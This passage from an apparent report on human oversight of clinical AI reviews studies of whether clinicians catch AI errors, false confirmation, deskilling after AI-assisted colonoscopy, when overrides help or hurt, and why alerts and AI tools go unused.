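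Baum and colleagues reply that people have reasons because of their roles. The patient's doctor has a particular duty to relieve that patient's pain, so a system that tracks this duty answers to the doctor. This helps identify who is responsible but doesn't settle conflicts. A patient may want the drug while the doctor worries about addiction and the state worries about resale, and all three concerns can be legitimate. Baum and colleagues accept that reasonable people will rank such concerns differently, and they ask that whoever sets the priorities write them down and let others challenge them. Whoever sets the priorities still has a good deal of power. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that designers tend to discard contributions that don't fit their framing of the problem, so inviting patients to take part may not be enough.

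### Whether a hospital could measure it

One publication that Hille and colleagues reviewed calls meaningful human control "difficult to translate into requirements and evaluate in completed systems", but parts of it seem testable. To test tracking, a hospital could write 50 pairs of invented patients, with the two patients in each pair identical except that one would rather wait. Physicians would then work through all 100 cases with the software at their normal pace. If the plan changes appropriately within 45 of the pairs, the arrangement responds to that preference, but if it changes in only 5, it mostly doesn't, even if the override button is easy to use.

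This tests only the reasons the hospital thought to include. Invented patients also state their preferences clearly, so the test would miss patients who keep quiet because they expect to be ignored. To find them, someone other than the treating doctor would have to interview real patients and compare their answers with their records.

Tracing looks simpler to check, because a hospital can ask the person in charge how the tool fails and whether they accept responsibility for it. A refusal would be a problem for the theory because, on Fischer and Ravizza's account, people who don't see themselves as open to praise or blame aren't morally responsible. A manager could therefore seem to escape responsibility by never thinking about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly avoid this problem by including people who are *in a position* to understand that others may blame them. A hospital can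 avoid it more simply by having someone accept responsibility in writing before it switches the tool on.

Staff could check causal power by cancelling a dummy order and seeing whether it stops in time. They could check epistemic access by asking physicians to explain the orders they have just signed. Intentions are harder to observe. None of these conditions has a set threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that how much responsiveness is required depends on the context, Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough, and Pozzi and Santoni de Sio leave concrete methods to future research. For now, a hospital could use such tests to show more convincingly that it lacks control than that it has enough.

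## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Researchers can test one part of control directly by giving clinicians wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. The four views depend on the result to different degrees. If clinicians rarely catch errors, it is hard to argue that patients are safer when a clinician decides every case, although doctors might still owe patients a human decision. People who want safety settled before the clinician sees an output already expect clinicians to miss errors, but even they rely on clinicians to recognise patients the tool wasn't designed for. A low catch rate would strengthen the case for checking some decisions only afterwards, because removing a reviewer who misses most mistakes does little harm. On the fourth view, a clinician who would approve a recommendation whether it was right or wrong does nothing to make the system respond to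 reasons.

A clinician can catch one error without recognising that the tool is faulty. Ruth Hallam's radiologist might reject a false growth finding as a fluke and carry on using the software. The hospital will switch off the growth comparison only if somebody notices that the false findings keep recurring.

### Missing a single error

By 2023 there was good evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave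 the correct rating 80% to 82% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

Correct suggestions may account for part of that gap by helping the radiologists, since the comparison is not with radiologists reading alone. A product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would also be unlikely to stay in use for long. But that many errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, so there is little reason to expect them to catch a larger share of the errors made by a tool that is seldom wrong.

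Sometimes clinicians miss an error because they have barely looked at the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze less often and for less time on these cases. Telling such readers to question the AI's answer may not help much, because they haven't examined the image closely enough to form a judgment of their own.

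A language model's answer can sound convincing even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. The researchers offered half the physicians the model's unaltered recommendations, and offered the other half recommendations with deliberate errors inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

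Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

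These averages understate the effect of an error, because even the flawed group got sound advice on half its cases. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the flawed group got about 62% of the other three right, compared with 90.5% for the other group. That is a large drop, but physicians who copied every error would presumably have got almost none of them right. In most of these cases, they either caught the error or reached the diagnosis without the AI. The trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, since both groups had an AI to consult, but it does show that a 20-hour course is not enough protection. Researchers have since tested a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

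Clinicians also catch some kinds of error much more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at one paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that either staff assembled from a template or a language model drafted for a clinician to check. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of those 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

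A likely explanation is that an invented statement is new to the doctor who saw the child, whereas a wrong expansion replaces something the doctor expects to read. "OM", for example, can stand for otitis media (an ear infection) or osteomyelitis (a bone infection). A doctor who wrote "OM" knows which one they meant, and may read that meaning into the software's wrong expansion.

The missed errors did little measurable harm. Families understood the two kinds of document equally well, and assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. Some doctors may have deliberately left harmless mistakes in. But 20 of the 44 errors remained even though clinicians changed most of the drafts, so a hospital can't judge the quality of review by the number of edits or an override rate.

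### A tool that gets steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people would notice a tool failing. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave its own answer for each. Participants were told that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

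Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change their minds. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second group to catch more errors.

Participants classified 81% of the first ten sounds correctly and 58% of the last ten. At the start they did worse than the AI alone, so they must have rejected some correct advice. As the AI failed, they did better than it did but worse than people working unaided. The unaided level comes from the first answers of the group that judged before seeing the AI. Those answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so harder sounds or fatigue are unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy.

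Afterwards, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed reduced reliability. That count may be too high, since the question implied that something had changed. The change was also large. When only two answers are possible, an AI that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right to anyone who realises it, because they can choose the opposite answer.

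The group that judged first got 52% of the last ten sounds right, barely better than chance, while the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%. People who judged first gave up right answers they had already committed to. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell during the experiment, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement when they should have questioned the AI's.

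Deferring to the AI was reasonable from the participants' point of view. Suppose a doctor judges 80% of heart sounds correctly, an AI really does judge 96% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the AI would be right and the doctor wrong 192 times, and the reverse would happen 32 times. When the two disagree, the doctor should therefore expect to be wrong six times out of seven. Deferring in any single case makes sense as long as the 96% figure is true.

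Frequent disagreement with the AI was the clue that this was no longer true. That doctor should expect to disagree with the AI on about two sounds in ten, but would disagree on eight of the last ten. Participants who recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's had the information to notice this, but few seem to have done so. A computer could have counted the disagreements for them. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once.

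In some ways the experiment made the fault harder to notice than it would be in a hospital, and in other ways easier. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, though experience made no measurable difference to the results. Participants had only a recording and a few facts about the patient, with no pulse, blood pressure or history to make them suspicious. A real fault would usually be smaller and come and go, making it harder to see, but hospital staff would have months to notice it and could compare notes with colleagues.

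### Learning from what happens to patients

Participants in the heart-sound experiment got no feedback on which answers were right. Doctors in practice often find out how their patients fared, and they might realize from this that a tool is misleading them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

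The 105 physicians in the first experiment imagined treating a rare disease, the invented "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it, whatever their label.

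The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the others, so they overestimated the drug's effect in the first group and were almost exactly right about the second.

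In the second experiment, which involved 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 0.

The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the evidence against the labels. At the rates in the two experiments, 100 patients with each label would on average have fared like this:

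| Experiment and label | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | All who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "high sensitivity" | 89 | 62 | 11 | 2 | 64 |
| Effective drug, "low sensitivity" | 56 | 39 | 44 | 9 | 48 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78 | 55 | 22 | 15 | 70 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37 | 26 | 63 | 44 | 70 |

With the effective drug, 64 of the "high sensitivity" patients recover, compared with 48 of the others. The whole difference arises because the physicians believed the label and treated more of the first group, but it makes the label look correct. To recognize this, a physician has to compare only the patients who got the drug. Their recovery rate is 70% in both groups (62 of 89 and 39 of 56). The physicians also had little chance to find out how "high sensitivity" patients do without the drug, because they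 left so few of them untreated.

The totals are equal for the useless drug, but the physician sees a patient take it and recover 55 times in one group and 26 times in the other. Someone who mainly remembers those successes will conclude that the drug works, and works better for the patients the AI picked out. The recoveries that would correct this impression happened to untreated patients, who are easy to forget when judging a drug. In an interview with Digital Health Insights, Vinas attributes the result partly to a *causal illusion*, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unconnected.

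The physicians' ratings fit this explanation. Those who gave more of the useless drug tended to rate it as more effective, with a correlation of 0.57 for the "low sensitivity" patients and 0.23 for the other group. These correlations can't show which came first, and physicians may have prescribed more of the drug because they already believed in it.

Some physicians may also have taken "effective" to mean the share of treated patients who got better. That share was 70% in each experiment, and the ratings for the "high sensitivity" group were close to it, at 69.5 and 68. A physician who read the question this way would rate even a useless drug at about 70. This would explain some of the overrating, but not why the physicians rated the drug lower for the other group, whose treated patients recovered just as often.

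Vinas and colleagues consider the possibility that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the label. They knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and probably assumed that somebody had validated the AI. Medical training also encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of how the physicians treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after sixty. By then, a typical physician in the second experiment had left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and watched about 13 of them recover anyway.

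The problem may be how people treat labels in general. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users, using labels they had not attributed to an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither the physicians' attitude to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability detectably affected how they used the drug. Hospitals therefore shouldn't assume that doctors who are sceptical of AI in general will recognise a particular label as misleading.

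A fair objection is that the task removed what makes a clinician useful, since nobody could examine the patients, question them or recognise that one of them was unusual. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a doctor who knows that Ruth has emphysema would notice that a recommendation doesn't suit her. They are better evidence against the idea that doctors will gradually learn from experience which recommendations to distrust. Outside the laboratory, outcomes arrive months later, many patients never come back, and doctors can fall into the same trap. If a risk score labels some patients as low risk and doctors order fewer tests for them, they will find less disease in those patients, and the score will look accurate.

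The harm to patients depends on whether the treatment works. Patients given the useless drug get no benefit and may go without something better. When the drug was effective, the physicians left 44 of every 100 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 22 more of them would have recovered with it.

### When the AI agrees with a mistake

Suppose Ruth's radiologist is in a hurry, opens last year's scan and compares her nodule with the wrong one. The radiologist concludes that the nodule has grown, and the software, which has made the same mistake, also reports growth. Without the AI, the radiologist might have doubted the finding and asked a colleague. Because the AI's result matches theirs, they recommend a biopsy. This is *false confirmation*, in which an AI's agreement reassures a clinician who is wrong.

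How often clinicians can notice that the AI is wrong depends on whether they and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong. The table uses an example of 1,000 cases with two possible answers, in which a clinician alone would be right about 800 and the AI is right about 900. In the first column of figures, their mistakes are unrelated, while in the second, half of the AI's 100 mistakes are in cases that the clinician also gets wrong.

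| | Unrelated mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 750 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 150 |
| Only the clinician right | 80 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 50 |

Overlap raises the number of falsely confirmed mistakes from 20 to 50. It also reduces the number of disagreements from 260 to 200, so a hospital that tracked disagreements might think things had improved. Some overlap is likely in practice, because a faint nodule is hard for both radiologists and software to detect, and a tool trained on doctors' past diagnoses can learn to miss the same patients the doctors missed.

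In the last ten trials of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was always wrong. Only two answers were possible, so the AI's answer contradicted every correct first answer and matched every incorrect one. To score well, a participant who began with eight right answers and two wrong ones would have had to keep those eight despite the AI's advice, and nothing would have prompted them to reconsider the other two.

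False confirmation does harm because the clinician stops doubting a wrong answer. It doesn't lower accuracy the way misleading advice does, since the clinician was already wrong. A doctor who is unsure may look again, order another test or ask the patient to come back in a month, but is less likely to do any of these if they think an independent check has settled the matter. It is unclear how much this happens in practice. Schlicker and colleagues report participants' average confidence, but not how confident they became in wrong answers that the AI had endorsed.

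The error is also hard to find afterwards, because the log of Ruth's case would show only that the radiologist accepted the recommendation. If the hospital reviews overrides and disagreements, as Awais and Rehman suggest, her case won't be included. It would be reviewed only under their other category, errors that later come to light, after she had already had the biopsy.

### Whether the skill to notice lasts

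To catch an AI's mistakes, a clinician has to be able to do the task without it. *Deskilling*, the loss of a clinical skill through reliance on a tool that performs the task, would therefore make clinicians worse at catching errors over time, even if they caught them well today. Emanuel and colleagues expect this to happen, which is one reason they predict that autonomous AI will come to outperform doctors who work with AI.

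The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of examinations that find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI systems that mark suspected growths on the screen raised this rate by about 8 percentage points. They investigated how doctors who had used such systems performed without them.

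Four Polish centres had introduced such a system at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

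Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell for most of the doctors. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

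A before-and-after comparison cannot support a conclusion that strong. No group of doctors carried on without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI came in. But they could not adjust fully for the reason for referral, which was unknown in 37% of cases.

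The doctors also seem to have become much busier. They did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI, and this doesn't include the 400 the researchers left out. Doctors who examine that many more patients in a similar time may well search less carefully, whether or not they have used AI.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to lose an ability within three months. They had probably got used to waiting for a marker on the screen, and searched less actively on days without the AI. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Such a habit might disappear after a week or two without the AI, but the study can't show whether it would, because the system was repeatedly switched back on.

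Two letters to the journal explain the change differently. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the bowel wall when AI was helping them, much as the mammography readers looked less at cases the AI had cleared. They worry that doctors start looking for the AI's markings instead of for growths. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call the change *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless unless a hospital fails to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent, faulty or misleading.

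Their comparison with calculators is reasonable for a skill that nobody needs any more, but doctors who are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes still need the skill they would be practising less. The Polish figures also don't show that the doctors turned their attention to anything more useful. If they had focused on the growths that matter most, one might expect them to find more *advanced adenomas*, the kind most likely to become cancer, but they found about 6 per 100 examinations in both periods. This suggests that the fall in detection was mainly in less dangerous growths, but the numbers are small, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half in advanced adenomas too.

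If the effect is real, trials that show AI improving detection may overstate its benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations before they start using AI. Once they are used to it, they find adenomas in 30% of examinations with AI and 22% without. A trial comparing the last two figures would show a gain of 8 percentage points, although detection has risen only 2 points since before AI was introduced. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori raise this possibility in their reply to the letters, but they say their own study only generates hypotheses and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

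There is little later evidence on deskilling. When Schlicker and colleagues raised the risk in November 2026, they cited only the Polish study for it. Their own experiment used 40 heart sounds and was too short to test for deskilling, but it does show that people can keep their unaided accuracy and still perform badly once they have seen the AI's answer. Maintaining doctors' unaided skills may therefore be necessary for catching errors, but not sufficient.

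Trainees may be at greater risk than the doctors in the Polish study, who had learned to search a bowel long before they had AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that doctors who train with AI may never learn to look the way the best endoscopists do. A before-and-after study would not detect this, because those doctors would have no earlier skill to lose.

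## Do overrides make decisions better?

A clinician who notices an AI's mistake still has to make a better decision. If Ruth Hallam's radiologist rightly doubts that her nodule has grown but then dismisses the nodule, the radiologist has replaced one error with another. Clinicians who override often enough to catch mistakes will also reject some correct recommendations. Whether overriding helps patients overall depends on whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

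### When overrides cost more than they save

Suppose an AI makes a recommendation in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 900. Clinicians override 40 of its 100 errors and reach the right answer in 30 of those cases. They also override 45 of its 900 correct recommendations and are wrong each time.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides and is right | Clinician overrides and is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
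| AI right (900) | 855 | 0 | 45 |
| AI wrong (100) | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The clinicians finish with 885 right answers (855 plus 30). Had they accepted everything, they would have had 900.

The clinicians in the example would improve on the decisions of a less accurate AI. Suppose they still correct 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct recommendations. If the AI is right in only 800 of 1,000 cases, they correct 60 of its 200 errors and wrongly override 40 of its 800 correct recommendations. They therefore get 820 cases right, 20 more than the AI would alone.

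These clinicians' overrides make the results worse if the AI is right in more than about 86% of cases. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that clinicians correct, and *w* the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly override. Overrides then correct errors in *c*(1 − *p*) of all cases and introduce them in *wp*. The two are equal when *p* = *c*/(*c* + *w*), which here is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%.

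Clinicians can't raise the break-even accuracy just by overriding less. If they halved both rates, correcting 15% of the AI's errors and wrongly changing 2.5% of its right answers, the break-even accuracy would still be 86%, though they would do less harm when the AI was more accurate than that. To raise it, they have to get better at telling the AI's errors from its right answers, which is hard when the AI is very accurate. If the AI were right 95% of the time and clinicians still wrongly changed 5% of its right answers, they would have to correct 95% of its errors to break even. This difficulty is the strongest part of the argument by Emanuel and colleagues that doctors will make a good AI's decisions worse.

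The calculation counts every error equally, but some medical errors do more harm than others. If the 30 corrections each prevent a missed cancer and the 45 wrong overrides each lead to an extra scan, most patients would prefer 885 correct decisions with overrides to 900 without them. Overriding is worthwhile in this example if a correction does more than one and a half times as much good as a wrong override does harm. A wrong override can also do more harm than a correction does good. For example, a radiologist who mostly overrides warnings will spare some people a needless biopsy but miss a few cancers.

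An AI might be right 90% of the time overall but less than 86% of the time for some group of patients, such as people with transplants. The same clinicians would still improve the results for that group. Some decisions, such as whether Ruth should wait three months for another scan, have no right answer of the kind the table assumes.

Finally, the example compares clinicians using AI with the AI alone. A hospital that would never let the AI act alone has more reason to compare them with clinicians who have no AI. If clinicians without AI would get 800 cases right, the 885 they get right with AI is a large improvement, even though they would get even more right by never overriding it.

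### Clinicians with AI, compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review that pooled experiments from many fields, distinguishes *human augmentation*, in which people with AI do better than people alone, from *human-AI synergy*, in which they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. It found no synergy on average, as people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

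*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, seems more encouraging. Most of the studies reported benefits from combining clinicians with AI, particularly in interpreting images and other diagnostic material. The two reviews don't necessarily conflict, since a clinician working with AI can do better than the clinician alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The healthcare studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

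*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found augmentation without synergy in an experiment on treatment plans. In the experiment, 250 physicians in China each wrote plans for three cases unaided, three with reference material, and three with an AI system that sets out possible treatments and what would have to be true for each to be suitable. A panel of 20 senior physicians had specified beforehand what a plan for each case should cover. The plans averaged 53 points out of 100 unaided, 61 with reference material and 66 with the AI.

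The AI's own plans, written in the same format, scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who had its help. The AI's plans were also shorter, so length doesn't explain the gap. The physicians' lower scores may not mean they made good advice worse, because the score measures how fully a plan states the panel's requirements, and a physician may omit something that seems obvious. The cases were on paper, and several of the researchers work for a company that helped develop the system, so the experiment doesn't show that patients would do better on the AI's plans.

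People and AI together can be more accurate than either alone if nobody has to decide when to override the AI. According to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) developed a method for merging clinicians' and language models' diagnoses of written cases, and the merged diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports their explanation that people and AI make systematically different errors, so each can make up for some of the other's. The clinician contributes a diagnosis, and a formula determines its weight. So clinicians may know things that would improve an AI's answer even if they are poor at judging when to reject it.

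Combining human and AI predictions doesn't always improve accuracy. At six emergency departments in New York, triage nurses and an AI model both predicted which patients the hospital would admit. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* reports that adding the nurses' predictions did not significantly improve the model's accuracy. When two yes-or-no predictions disagree, always siding with the more accurate source gives only that source's accuracy. The second prediction helps when there is some sign of which one is right in that case. The study also tested how well nurses predict what doctors will do, and a nurse who is good at judging what a patient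 needs may not be especially good at that.

### Clinicians who reject good advice

Wrong overrides, which can come from algorithm aversion, get less attention than the opposite mistake, accepting bad advice. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, say that harm to patients from wrongly overruling a correct AI seems largely under-researched. Their example of the danger is a 2015 roller coaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park, which seriously injured five people after a person overruled a computerised safety system.

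*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a large trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool based on the language model GPT-4o. The tool read the notes as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Officers could accept, change or ignore its advice.

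Six family physicians then reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. At most 82 of the 232 rejected pieces of advice were neutral or poor, so the officers rejected at least 150 pieces of good advice, and probably more.

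The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. The officer fully accepted or fully rejected the advice in 427 cases. Even if all of those responses were unjustified, the officer took only part of the advice in at least 289 of the 716 unjustified cases. The physicians therefore disagreed with about half or more of the partial acceptances.

The figures show that the officers often failed to use advice that experts considered sound, but not why. Algorithm aversion shouldn't be assumed to explain every case. The officers may not have known how often the advice was good. Some may have been in a hurry, and others may have known that a patient couldn't afford the recommended test. The reviewers worked from records and could have missed such reasons.

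It is unclear whether following more of the tool's advice would have helped patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose officers didn't. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

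In 2,000 consultations that the panel assessed, officers with the tool were more likely to write down an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Outcomes did not measurably differ, perhaps because the clinics, which had regular audits, were already good, or because most of these patients would have recovered anyway. This result is also a reason not to judge AI by the quality of its advice alone.

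### Alerts that nobody acts on

Hospital alerts, like the advice in the Kenyan clinics, appear without anyone asking for them. The best-known success among them is an older sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports two years of results from five US hospitals. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 73% within three hours. It detected 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the evaluated alerts were for patients with confirmed sepsis.

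The other 62%, more than 17,000 alerts, were apparently false alarms. If a hospital counted each dismissal as an override, it would report a very high override rate, even though clinicians took the tool seriously and seem to have used it well.

According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed. The review takes this as evidence that an alert can improve outcomes, but the researchers didn't assign response times at random. Alerts may go unanswered for patients who are on the busiest wards or whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and those patients might have died more often anyway.

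*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. This low rate may reflect the model's poor performance rather than negligence. In an independent validation described in the intensive care review, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

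Suppose both figures held at the same hospital. Of every 1,000 alerts, 120 would be correct and staff would respond to 130. With that same 13% response rate, staff would reach about 16 of the patients with sepsis if they picked alerts at random, but could reach all 120 if they were very good at judging which alerts mattered.

### Tools that nobody opens

With many tools, the clinician has to do something to get a recommendation. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial of a stethoscope that records heart sounds and an electrical trace for 15 seconds and uses AI to look for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. The trial randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive the stethoscopes and training or to carry on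 as usual. After a year, practices with the stethoscopes had not diagnosed more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports no significant increase in diagnoses of the other two conditions.

The main reason seems to be that doctors rarely used the stethoscope. The practices with the device had 701,933 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations, fewer than two for every 100 patients. If the people examined were typical patients, doubling their chance of a diagnosis would have raised the total number of diagnoses by only about 2%. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes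 show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker explains that the device added steps to routine care and fitted poorly with electronic records.

Newspapers had earlier reported that the stethoscope doubled or tripled diagnoses. Those figures compare patients whom doctors examined with the device to similar patients at the other practices. For heart failure, the rate was 2.33 times as high. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that this comparison is no longer randomised evidence, because it depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups. The researchers also had enough data for only about half of the people examined. Doctors presumably used the device when they already suspected heart trouble, and those patients would have received more diagnoses with an ordinary stethoscope too. The device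 may well work, but the randomised comparison shows only that giving it to practices wasn't enough to raise diagnoses.

Doctors' use of an AI system can also fall within a single working day. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot study in *Nature Medicine*, tested such a system in an emergency department for four weeks. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that the study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the AI. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The average patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

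Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but the department may also get busier later in a shift, or doctors may have already settled the plans for more of their patients. Fatigue within a shift also doesn't explain why use fell from week to week. Doctors might have found that the system seldom gave them new information. They did keep using it for some things, and the odds of opening it were about three times as high when they needed a radiology consultation.

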